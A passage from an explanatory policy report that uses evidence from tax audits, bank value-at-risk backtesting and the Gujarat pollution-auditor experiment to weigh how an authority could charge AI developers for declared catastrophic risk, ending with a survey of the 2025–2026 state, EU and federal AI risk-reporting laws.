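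Among people who received no letter, 13.4 percent changed their return. Receiving a letter raised that share by 1.65 percentage points, and almost all the additional changes raised taxable income. The letter that said an audit was certain had about twice the effect of the one that gave a 50 percent chance. Because the letters were assigned at random, this is some of the best evidence that people respond to the audit rate itself.

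The response is small, partly because employees have little income that they can hide. It is also a response to a change in the audit rate, not in the detection probability. Among people whom the authority had not audited the year before, the letters also seem to have led a few to correct mistakes that would have made them overpay. Kleven and colleagues attribute this to people checking their returns more carefully. A developer that expects an audit might likewise recheck its test logs, which would catch careless understatement as well as deliberate lies.

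In Denmark, the marginal tax rate on income rises from 49 to 62 percent at a set threshold, and nearly five times as many self-employed people reported income right around it as in neighbouring ranges. Much of this clustering remained after auditors corrected the returns. Kleven and colleagues estimate that illegal evasion accounted for roughly a third of the response to the higher rate among the self-employed, and legal adjustments or real changes in behaviour for the rest. Undetected evasion would make the legal part look larger than it is. If a risk charge jumped at a certain declared risk, developers would have a similar reason to arrange their systems and calculations to fall just below it, and an auditor might find nothing illegal.

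### The odd result in Minnesota

In a smaller experiment in 1995, Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers that it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit* (Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod) compared them with people who received no letter. Low- and middle-income people who got the letter paid more tax than the year before, relative to those who did not. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade, such as those with income from farming or self-employment. For people without such income, the difference was not statistically significant.

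The tax reported by high-income people instead fell sharply relative to the group without letters. Kleven and colleagues point out that this fall was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. Slemrod said in the University of Michigan's *Tax time brings out procrastinators and evaders* that the letter didn't lead these people to hire professional help, because most of them already used tax preparers. He thought it might have changed what they and their preparers discussed.

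An earlier version by Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod (1998), *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, suggests that wealthy taxpayers may see an audit as a negotiation, with the return as their opening offer. Suppose an auditor thinks a developer owes $100 million and usually settles halfway between that figure and the declared one. A developer that declares $100 million pays $100 million, while one that declares $10 million pays $55 million. Announcing an audit may also remove a reason for caution. Someone who is unsure whether an audit will come may avoid a very low declaration because it would attract attention, but once the audit is certain, a low declaration can't make it more likely.

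This may matter a great deal for a risk charge, because an authority that audits every developer every year gives them all the same advance warning as the Minnesota letter. Developers are also less like Danish employees than like Minnesota's high earners, who have advisers and complicated affairs. An authority could discourage developers from declaring a low figure as an opening offer by calculating the penalty from the original declaration and refusing to settle for less than it can prove.

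### Declarations in the years after an audit

An audit changes what people believe and usually makes them declare more. The honesty condition leaves out this learning because the standard model assumes that taxpayers already know the odds. In *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) used random audits by the British tax authority and found that people reported more tax for at least five years afterwards. The effect lasted longer for steadier kinds of income. They explain this by the information the audit gives the authority, which makes a later drop in steady income look suspicious.

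American studies also find that audits have lasting effects. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) used random IRS audits and estimated that the additional tax people paid in later years was at least three times what the audit itself collected. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) followed randomly audited Americans over several years and found similarly lasting effects.

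The British explanation suggests that these lasting effects will be weaker for AI. A pension stays much the same from year to year, so an authority that has checked it once knows roughly what to expect. A developer may replace its model within a year and give the new one tools the old one lacked. An audit of last year's safeguards would then be less useful for checking this year's declaration.

The way the authority conducts an audit matters too. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) covers about 380,000 self-employed Americans. For the 2014 tax year, the IRS audited more than 3,000 of them face to face and almost 14,000 by letter. A face-to-face audit costs the IRS an average of $6,418, and an audit by letter $564. By 2023 the IRS conducted about 85 percent of individual audits by letter, whereas in the 1990s it conducted more than 80 percent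 in person.

The IRS chose whom to audit by risk rather than at random, so Beer and colleagues reweighted the unaudited taxpayers to match the audited ones on more than 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score. They then compared how much each group's reported tax changed. They separated audits that began before the taxpayer filed the next year's return from those that began afterwards. The later audits served as a check, since they couldn't have affected a return that was already filed.

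| Type of audit | Began before the next return | Began after the next return |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Reported tax up 42%, averaged over two years | Up 21% |
| By letter | Down 3% in the first year and 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

Face-to-face audits consistently made people declare more. Early audits by letter made them declare slightly less, and Beer and colleagues could not establish why. The topics of the letters don't explain it, and neither does the impersonal format, since later letters had a strong positive effect. The drop after the early letters came mainly from people who had reported no taxable income and from the highest-earning quarter of those who had reported some.

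Many people may not take an audit by letter seriously. Beer and colleagues cite a survey in which most people audited this way said they had not been audited, and a report that 40 percent never answer the IRS's notices. An AI authority that sent developers a questionnaire to save money would probably have a similar problem, though a company's lawyers would answer the questionnaire.

An audit that finds nothing may also do harm. In 2020 the same researchers published a study of about 7,500 self-employed Americans. In the year after an audit that added to their tax bill, people reported about 64 percent more taxable income than they would have without it. After an audit that added nothing, they reported about 15 percent less. Some of them had been honest and may have concluded that they had been too scrupulous. Others had hidden income that the examiner missed, and learned that hiding it was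 safer than they had thought. Kasper and Alm note that the two groups are hard to tell apart because an authority rarely knows what someone owed. To separate them, they designed a laboratory game with 333 players and varied the share of undeclared income that an audit uncovers.

Audits of AI developers may often miss understatements, which is a serious concern because a failed audit can make lying look profitable. Suppose a developer's first declaration contains a careless error that lowers its risk charge. The developer thinks the auditors' proof rate is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.1, for an average of 0.35. The authority audits everyone and has set θ at 2.33. By the honesty condition, deliberate understatement is unprofitable, since 0.35 × 3.33 is more than 1. If the auditors miss the error, the developer should lower its estimate of the proof rate to about 0.25. Lying then looks profitable,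 since 0.25 × 3.33 is less than 1. If the auditors had caught the error, the estimate would have risen to 0.53. A few thorough audits may therefore deter more than many superficial ones, and the authority should avoid telling a developer exactly what its auditors examined and failed to find.

In laboratory games, players often declare less straight after an audit, apparently because they think another is unlikely to follow so soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they believed a second shell was unlikely to land in the same place. *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022), by Matthias Kasper and Matthew Rablen, considers why the effect appears more in games than in real life. Outside the laboratory, people think that what they declare affects their risk of an audit. In the games, a computer selects players regardless of what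 they declare, so they may fall back on poor rules of thumb about chance. Developers audited every year could not make this mistake about whether they would be audited, but they might make it about which part of the declaration the auditors would examine next.

### What companies do

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals, and the research on companies is thinner and less reassuring. Hoopes, Mescall and Pittman (2012), in *Do IRS Audits Deter Corporate Tax Avoidance?*, compared large American public companies across periods and groups with different audit rates. They estimated that raising the chance of an audit from 19 to 37 percent would increase a company's tax by nearly 2 percentage points of its income. Companies therefore seem to pay more tax when audits are more likely. But the IRS didn't set these rates at random, and the measure includes legal avoidance as well as false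 reporting.

Audits kept individuals in the British and American studies more honest for years, but companies responded differently. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used confidential IRS records and found that corporations became gradually more aggressive about reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. This may be because companies calculate their chances of being audited, expecting the IRS to leave them alone for a while after an audit and becoming careful again as the next one approaches.

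An authority that audits every developer every year would leave no such quiet period. But it could create one by accident if it examined different parts of the declaration on a fixed timetable, such as biological risks one year and hacking risks the next. A company that worked out the timetable could understate each risk in the years when the authority was examining another.

Companies can also adjust the parts of a declaration that no one checks. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority told firms that their declared revenue was lower than other records implied. Many firms corrected the revenue figure but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit and tax bill hardly changed. The authority had much less outside evidence about costs than about revenue.

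Concern for its reputation may restrain a company that a fine would not, but aggressive reporting could also improve a company's reputation. Slemrod suggests that some investors might see aggressive tax planning as a sign that a company manages everything else shrewdly. Similarly, a developer known for declaring low risk might attract customers who believe its declarations, at least until an auditor disproved one.

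None of these studies tests what companies do when they must declare a probability. Tax aggressiveness usually concerns how the law applies to known transactions, whereas a developer would have to state its own opinion about an event that has never happened. The studies also cover thousands of firms, so researchers can average out the peculiarities of each one. There are fewer than ten leading AI developers, so the attitudes of one chief executive could matter more than any average.

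### The missing evidence on penalties

Researchers know much more about audits than about penalties. A tax authority can randomly choose whom to audit or send letters to and compare the results, but it can't easily fine one person twice as much as another for the same offence, since the law sets the same penalties for everyone. The Danish letters changed only the audit rate, and Danish examiners rarely impose fines. The Minnesota letter promised an examination but not an unusual penalty. Beer and colleagues compared kinds of audit.

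Laboratory games can vary the fine, but the 1978 experiment varied it together with the audit rate, and Spicer and Thomas kept it fixed. Alm and colleagues estimated a separate effect of penalties, but for students playing for modest sums. Outside the laboratory, the closest evidence comes from statistical studies of tax records. *The Determinants of Individual Income Tax Compliance*, which analyzes American states from 1982 to 1991, finds that audits, the matching of third-party documents and criminal tax convictions all had significant effects on compliance. A conviction, however, involves much more than a fine. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such studies, as Kleven and colleagues explain, because authorities tend to enforce the law harder where evasion is worse.

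The penalty rate for a risk charge therefore rests almost entirely on the calculation in the honesty condition. Nobody has tested whether a θ of 2.33 deters a large company more than a θ of 0.75 at the same detection probability. There is much better evidence that raising the detection probability reduces misreporting, and the Danish results suggest that people respond to it even when penalties are close to zero.

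### Who could report on an AI developer

If a declaration of AI risk is like the Danish income that only the taxpayer reported, the most effective step would be to get information from someone other than the developer. Employers are unusually good sources of information about income because they know exactly what they paid, report on all their workers every year, and usually have a reason to report the full amount, since wages reduce their taxable profit. No outsider knows a developer's probability of causing a catastrophe, but several know some of the facts needed to estimate it.

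Compute providers, which rent out the chips that developers use to train and run their models, could report the date and size of every large training run and how much computing each model uses afterwards. These reports would expose any model the developer had not declared, but they would not show whether its safeguards work. The provider also earns money from the developer and sometimes owns part of it, so it lacks an employer's reason to report wages in full. A developer with its own data centres would have no provider to report on it.

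Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, could send their results to the authority when they send them to the developer. This would stop a developer from leaving out an unfavourable test. Its value would depend on whether the evaluators choose their own tests and on who pays them, since auditors paid by the firms they audit have done poor work in other industries.

Customers see how a system behaves in ordinary use, which is why deVadoss would have cloud platforms and app stores report the real traffic. Companies that buy from other companies can be useful informants. In *No Taxation without Information* (2015), Pomeranz studied letters that Chile's tax authority sent to randomly chosen firms, threatening audits of their value-added tax. The firms corrected their reporting mainly on sales to consumers. Business buyers already wanted receipts so they could reclaim the tax,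 and that paper trail left less to correct. An AI developer's customers might have a similar motive if the developer had to compensate them for each documented failure of a safeguard. But customers will mostly report common failures, and may never see the rare misuse attempts that account for most of the risk.

Unlike the other sources, whistleblowers can supply evidence of what the developer itself believed, such as a board paper with a higher estimate. Kleven and colleagues cite their earlier theoretical work, which concludes that a large firm that keeps proper business records can't sustain collusion with its workers to evade tax, even when audits are rare and penalties low. When many employees know the truth, one of them is likely to fall out with the firm and reveal it. The same should hold for an AI developer with hundreds of safety staff, but less well if only three or four people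 see the final calculation. Whistleblowing is also irregular. Employers' reports arrive every January, but a developer with loyal staff could go for years without anyone coming forward.

Denmark's tax authority fills in each tax return from third-party information before the taxpayer sees it, so it can see every change the taxpayer makes. An AI authority could likewise fill in each declaration with the training runs that compute providers reported and the failure rates that evaluators measured, and require the developer to justify any changes.

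Developers might respond to a correction as the Ecuadorian firms did. In the earlier example, a developer declared a 1 in 10,000 risk of a biological attack. If an evaluator reports that the safeguards fail 20 percent of the time, not 2 percent, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000. The developer could accept the correction but argue that an attacker who gets past the safeguards succeeds 1 time in 200 instead of 1 in 20. That would return the declared risk to 1 in 10,000, but the estimate would no longer include a figure that the auditors could prove wrong.

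## What happened where banks and factories reported on themselves

Large banks already make something close to a risk declaration when they tell their supervisors how much they could lose on their trades. The estimate helps determine how much capital they must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. It generally costs banks more than borrowed money, so a low estimate saves them money, as it would for an AI developer that pays a risk charge. Supervisors have compared these estimates with actual losses since the late 1990s, and those comparisons are the best available evidence on how companies behave when they declare their own risk.

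### Value-at-risk and the multiplier

In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on common standards, decided to let banks measure their trading risk with their own models. A bank's model estimates its value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that its trading book (the shares, bonds, currencies and other assets it trades) should exceed on only 1 trading day in 100. A bank that reports a VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year.

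The bank converts this figure into a ten-day loss, usually by multiplying it by the square root of 10, which gives $158 million. It then multiplies that by at least 3, so it must hold at least about $474 million in capital.

Supervisors backtest the model by comparing each day's result with that day's VaR. A day on which the bank loses more than its VaR counts as an exception, and five or more exceptions in 250 days raise the multiplier. *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2021) sets out the original steps in the multiplier and the ones that replaced them. The table adds how often two banks would reach each step, one that reports an accurate VaR and one that reports a VaR about a fifth too low, so that its losses exceed it on 3 days in 100.

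| Exceptions in 250 days | Original multiplier | Replacement multiplier | Chance if VaR is accurate | Chance if VaR is a fifth too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 12.8% |
| 5 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 6.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 2.7% | 13.8% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 0.3% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22.1% |

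The chances in the two columns hold if trading results follow a bell curve and each day is independent of the others. Banks with up to four exceptions are in the green zone, those with five to nine are in the yellow zone, and those with ten or more are in the red zone, where the supervisor may forbid the model. An accurate bank still has an 11 percent chance of leaving the green zone in any year, while the understating bank has a 13 percent chance of staying in it. The Committee used three zones because no single threshold would catch most bad models without rejecting many good ones.

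The steps are more like a correction than a penalty, as the Basel Committee explained in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers 98 percent of days instead of 99 percent. If returns follow a bell curve, the VaR would have to be about 14 percent larger to cover 99 percent, so the multiplier rises by roughly that much, from 3 to 3.4. The increase corrects the bank's future capital but does not charge the bank for the period when it held too little.

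Based on the table, if the low-reporting bank carries on for years, its capital averages about 2.94 times its true VaR (before the ten-day conversion), compared with 3.05 times for the honest bank. Understating still lowers its average capital by nearly 4 percent, on top of what it saves in the first year, before the exceptions have accumulated. This calculation leaves out the burden of answering a supervisor's questions and the chance of losing permission to use the model, which probably deter banks more than the multiplier does.

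The replacement rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, apply the multiplier to expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, instead of to VaR. They halve the penalties, which Sizova objects to, but they also halve the starting multiplier, so five exceptions still raise it by 13 percent and ten by 33 percent. Other changes are stricter. Supervisors now test individual trading desks as well as the whole bank, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch from its model to a standard formula. The bank must explain every exception. If it cannot produce the VaR or the trading result for a day, that day also counts as an exception, so a bank cannot avoid exceptions by losing its records. The Basel Committee postponed these rules to January 2023, and some countries have delayed them further.

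### Banks that are short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) report in *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* that banks that most need to save capital understate their risk the most. They collected 497 quarterly observations of VaR figures and exceptions from the financial reports of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013.

Their test works because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher VaR, so its losses should still exceed that VaR on 1 day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR much more often than this has reported too low a figure for the risk it took, whether that risk was large or small.

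Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's equity (its capital as a share of its assets) fell by one standard deviation, a typical-sized swing, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. They compared each bank with its own usual record and with other banks in the same quarter, so a bank's general lack of skill or a market-wide shock can't explain the difference. They roughly estimate that the bank with less equity understated its VaR by about 20 percent, like the second bank in the table.

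This comparison can't rule out that a bank badly prepared for the 2008 financial crisis lost capital and had a failing model at the same time, without intending to mislead anyone. Begley and colleagues therefore looked for a point where the incentive to understate risk changes suddenly but the quality of the model probably doesn't. They found one in the multiplier schedule. The fifth exception in a year adds 0.40 to the multiplier and prompts questions from a supervisor. Each of the next few adds only 0.10 or 0.15, and the supervisor is already asking questions by then. So a bank that expects to stay in the green zone has more reason to avoid understating its risk than one that expects to leave it anyway.

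Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the previous three quarters, which could expect to stay in the green zone, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter. Banks with four to eight, which could expect to be in the yellow zone, averaged 2.38. The gap was almost as wide among only the banks with two to seven past exceptions. Low equity was also associated with more exceptions among the yellow-zone banks than among the green-zone ones.

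This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on only 24 yellow-zone observations, against 392 green-zone ones. Past exceptions are also a sign of a bad model, so some of the gap would exist even if every bank reported honestly. Bad models are less likely to explain the whole gap, though, because the researchers found no similar jump when they moved the threshold to other points on the scale.

For catastrophic risk, the most important finding is Begley and colleagues' conclusion that supervisors learn least from banks' reports when the whole financial system is under strain, which is when capital is hardest to raise and accurate reports are most valuable. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter from 2002 to 2006, far fewer than an accurate VaR would produce. The average rose to 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, then fell to 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment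 bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation fall in equity was associated with about 4.35 more exceptions, compared with about one more at other times.

Their evidence of deliberate understatement also depends heavily on the quarters from mid-2007 to the end of 2009. When they left those quarters out and still compared each bank with its own record and with other banks, they could no longer distinguish the effect of equity from zero. Low equity may lead banks to understate risk only in a crisis, or understatement in calm markets may cause too few exceptions for the test to detect it.

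### Choosing a softer method

Banks can also understate risk without causing many exceptions, by choosing a method that gives low figures in ordinary times. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, looked at the choices inside the models of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. They compared three choices that the rules leave to the bank:

- A bank can simulate many possible market movements at random (the Monte Carlo method), or replay past movements. Banks using Monte Carlo reported VaR about 10 percent higher.
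- It can estimate the ten-day loss directly, or scale up a one-day figure. Banks that scaled up reported about 13 percent more.
- It can use the minimum of one year of past data, or more. Banks that used more reported about 50 percent more.

Banks with low equity were about 30 percent less likely to make choices that raised their reported risk. Outside periods of turmoil, the softer choices rarely led to enough exceptions to trigger a penalty. The revised paper, Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), also finds that banks using a softer simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk.

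The evidence for the ten-day loss is stronger than the evidence for the 50 percent figure. Many banks switched from one way of calculating the ten-day loss to the other, so the researchers could compare the same bank before and after. Banks seldom changed how much past data they used, so the 50 percent figure compares different banks, which may differ in many other ways. The banks with longer records also had about 38 percent more exceptions, mostly because of the 2008 crisis, so their method wasn't safer during the crisis.

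A risk charge would face the same difficulty, as the one-try assumption in the earlier biology example showed. Mariathasan and colleagues suggest that regulators prescribe more of the method for banks, and an AI authority could do the same. But they warn that when banks adopt similar models, the whole system becomes more exposed to whatever those models leave out. If every AI developer had to use one method that left out a route to catastrophe, every declaration would be too low in the same way, and comparing developers would not reveal the error.

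Requiring banks to get supervisors' approval for major model changes helped only partly. Banks with low equity were 12 to 14 percentage points less likely than other banks to move to a stricter model. They were no more likely to get a looser one approved, which Mariathasan and colleagues take as a sign that supervisors turned down some looser models, although the study's data covered only approved changes.

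### When a supervisor sees everything

*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2017) argues that closer monitoring can also lead a bank to learn less about its own risk. In its example, a bank wants to invest in a project that costs $1 and pays $2 if it succeeds. There are four equally likely cases, in which the chance of success is 10, 40, 40 and 80 percent. Only the 80 percent case is worth investing in for society. The bank owes money to lenders who would bear part of any loss, so it also wants to invest in one of the two 40 percent cases, the one where it has little else to lose.

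The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the exact case, or a crude one that shows only whether the case is the worst. If the supervisor sees every model, the bank builds only the crude one, because the supervisor could use a detailed one to block the 40 percent investment that the bank wants. When the crude model rules out the worst case, the average prospects look good enough for the supervisor to approve, and the bank invests in all three remaining cases. If the supervisor sees only the crude model, the bank also builds a detailed one for itself and uses it to avoid one of the bad investments, which leaves both sides better off. If the bank owes only $0.80 instead of $1, it gains enough from the detailed model to build it even when the supervisor sees every model.

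Leitner and Yilmaz assume that the supervisor can't order the bank to build a particular model. An AI authority could require specific tests, but it would still rely on the developer to voluntarily look for risks that nobody had thought to list. It could promise not to base the charge on exploratory tests for a fixed period, but the developer could then label an alarming test as exploratory.

### Penalties that would make honesty pay

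Sizova asks how a supervisor could set capital and penalties together so that a bank would want to report truthfully. In her model, a bank knows its own probability of failure, ω, and reports some figure to the supervisor. The report determines how much capital it must hold, K, and the penalty it will pay if it fails, T. If the bank cares only about its average result, it chooses the report that makes K + ωT smallest. A truthful report is the best choice only if, at every level of risk,

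K′(ω) = −ω × T′(ω).

K′ is how much the capital requirement rises when the reported risk rises a little, and T′ is how much the penalty changes. Reporting slightly less risk saves the bank K′ now, so the average penalty must rise by the same amount so that the bank gains nothing by underreporting. Because the bank pays the penalty only with probability ω, the penalty itself must rise by K′/ω. For a risk of 1 in 1,000, every dollar saved on capital must add $1,000 to the penalty.

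If the AI risk charge from the earlier sections replaces the capital requirement, the developer pays $100 billion times its declared risk, ω. The condition gives a penalty of $100 billion times the natural logarithm of 1/ω, plus a constant. Apart from the constant, this is the catastrophe fine from the logarithmic scoring rule. A developer that declared 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would pay $230 billion more after a catastrophe. Sizova's model also requires that no bank ever owes more than it has. Under that limit, the supervisor does best to give all the riskiest banks the same capital requirement and penalty, so the scheme no longer rewards them for becoming safer.

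In this model, more cautious banks need smaller penalties, and Sizova finds that Basel's penalty schedule could induce honest reports only from banks more cautious than real ones appear to be. The 19 banks in her data reported 98 changes to their risk models from 2002 to 2016. Of these, 53 lowered the capital the banks needed, 30 raised it, and the rest had no clear effect. One more exception in the previous year made a bank only about 3 percentage points more likely to move to a stricter model. After the United States tightened its market risk rules in 2013, American banks had about 2.5 times as many exceptions as the other banks. These results come from a draft, and banks tend to change their models when markets are changing, so the exceptions after a change may reflect the markets as much as the models.

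### Letting banks name their own maximum loss

In 1995 Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed setting capital requirements without having supervisors check banks' risk models. Under their pre-commitment approach, a bank would name the largest loss it expected its trading book to make over a set period, such as the next quarter, and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty.

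A well-chosen penalty would make the bank declare a sensible maximum loss. Suppose capital costs the bank 2.5 cents per dollar each quarter, and the penalty is $2.50 for every dollar of loss beyond the declared maximum. Raising the maximum by one dollar costs 2.5 cents and saves $2.50 if the loss turns out larger. The bank will raise its maximum until the chance of exceeding it is 1 in 100 each quarter, because the cost then equals the average saving. The supervisor could halve that chance to 1 in 200 by doubling the penalty.

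The main objection is that the penalty doesn't deter a nearly insolvent bank. Suppose a bank has $100 million of capital left and names a maximum loss of $20 million. If it then loses $60 million, it owes a penalty of $100 million but has only $40 million to pay it with. Like the nearly bankrupt developer described earlier, the bank does best to name a low figure and take a risky bet. Supervisors might also hesitate to fine a bank that had just suffered heavy losses, since the fine could make it fail, and banks would know that.

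The Federal Reserve asked for public comments on pre-commitment in 1995. The New York Clearing House ran a pilot with a group of large banks in 1996 and 1997, without real penalties. By then the Basel Committee had chosen internal models with backtesting, and no major supervisor adopted pre-commitment. Later evidence from Begley and colleagues suggests that the objection was sound, since even under the Basel rules the banks with the least equity understated the most. They propose making the penalty depend on a bank's capital and on the state of the whole banking system, but a larger fine for weak banks would run into the same objection. Withdrawing permission to use the model is a better threat, because it would hurt even a bank that couldn't pay a fine.

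### Backtesting an AI developer

About 250 times a year, a bank's supervisor can compare the risk the bank declared with what happened. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons, and years without one are weak evidence that a declaration was accurate, so the Basel method can check only the parts of an AI declaration that deal with frequent events.

For example, an independent team could attack a developer's safeguards 1,000 times every working day, and the developer would declare a number of successful attacks that it expected the team to exceed on only 1 day in 100. The chances in the table would then apply directly. If that number were so low that the team exceeded it on an average of 3 days in 100, the developer would have an 87 percent chance of five or more exceptions in a year. Under the same rule on missing data, a day without complete logs would count against the developer. Pre-commitment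 could also apply: the developer would name the most safeguard failures it expected in a quarter and pay a penalty for any beyond that number.

A risk model's good record on ordinary days can be a poor guide to how it will perform in a crisis. Over the 20 quarters from 2002 to 2006, an accurate bank should have had about 12 or 13 exceptions. The banks in the sample averaged fewer than two. A supervisor looking only at backtests at the end of 2006 would have thought the banks were overstating their risk, but within a year or two many of their models were failing. An AI developer could likewise forecast everyday safeguard failures accurately for years and still badly misjudge the risk of a determined group attacking a more capable model.

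Begley and colleagues also suggest comparing each bank with the average of the others, so that a supervisor can separate understatement from bad luck that affected everyone. This is less promising for AI developers, because there are fewer than ten of them, their systems differ, and they may all be understating the same risk.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Banks report to government supervisors. Many industries instead rely on private auditors that the companies choose and pay. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose that client, along with other clients who hear about it.

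Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a new auditing system in the Indian state of Gujarat, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 factories in two industrial regions to the new system for two years, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

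Under the new system, factories could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and auditors reported that about 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit. The same audit firms also reported more accurately under the new system than under the old one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors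 with honest ones.

The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, who presumably expected the regulator to act on honest reports of very high emissions. The reduction was modest compared with the large improvement in reporting, but the factories made it by their own choice, since the experiment changed only how the regulator learned about them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

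The experiment changed the assignment, the pay and the rechecking at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. The honesty condition suggests how they may work together. An auditor who reports falsely to please a client gains the client's future business. If an authority rechecks a fifth of reports and always spots a false one, θ would have to be at least 4 to remove that gain. An auditor who gained $2 million from a false report would then have to lose $10 million in total when caught. Random assignment and central payment remove most of the gain because the client has no future business to offer, so rechecking mainly has to catch carelessness and bribes.

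More inspections alone did much less. In a related experiment with the same regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) more than doubled the inspection rate for half of 960 factories. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already sending its own inspections to the factories it suspected of polluting the most, and the researchers estimate that these reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

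This evidence applies to AI more directly than the evidence from banks does, because the auditor's conflict of interest doesn't depend on what it measures. A firm that tests an AI model for its developer wants to be hired again, just as a firm that measures a factory's smoke does. An authority could collect audit fees from developers, choose each developer's auditor by lottery and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating a fifth of the work would add about $16 million a year to the $80 million that eight audits cost in the earlier example.

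The effect would be weaker for audits of AI risk. Gujarat's auditors took measurements that another engineer could repeat with the same kind of instrument. A second team could repeat a test of an AI system's safeguards but couldn't verify the judgments that turn the results into a probability, so the authority should judge auditors only on the tests.

Gujarat also had enough audit firms to assign them by lottery, so that auditors did not depend on their clients. Only a few organisations can test the most capable AI models, and they need the developer's cooperation to get deep access. An evaluator that offends a developer might get slower or narrower access the next year, whoever pays its fee. To get the benefit that Gujarat got from central payment, the law would have to guarantee auditors the same access to every developer and let the authority treat a refusal of access as a failed test.

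## Rules on AI developers' risk reports, and the record so far

An authority that wanted to charge AI developers for the risk they create would probably start from the reports they already have to file. California has required such reports since January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and a bill is pending in the US Congress. These laws require a written safety policy, an account of what the developer's risk assessments found, and reports of serious incidents, but none requires a developer to state the probability of a catastrophe.

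### What developers must declare

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a model. The law firm O'Melveny notes that developers must also regularly report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risk from models they use internally.

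SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require an outside audit. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

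New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has the same penalties but adds audits. According to a summary in the National Law Review (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it and send it to the state. The law also protects employees who report dangers or violations.

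The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine developers for intentional or negligent breaches, including misleading answers to its requests for information. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

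Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It would require frameworks and public reports like California's, plus a yearly audit of whether the developer followed its framework. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department summaries of the risks from internal use, normally at least every three months.

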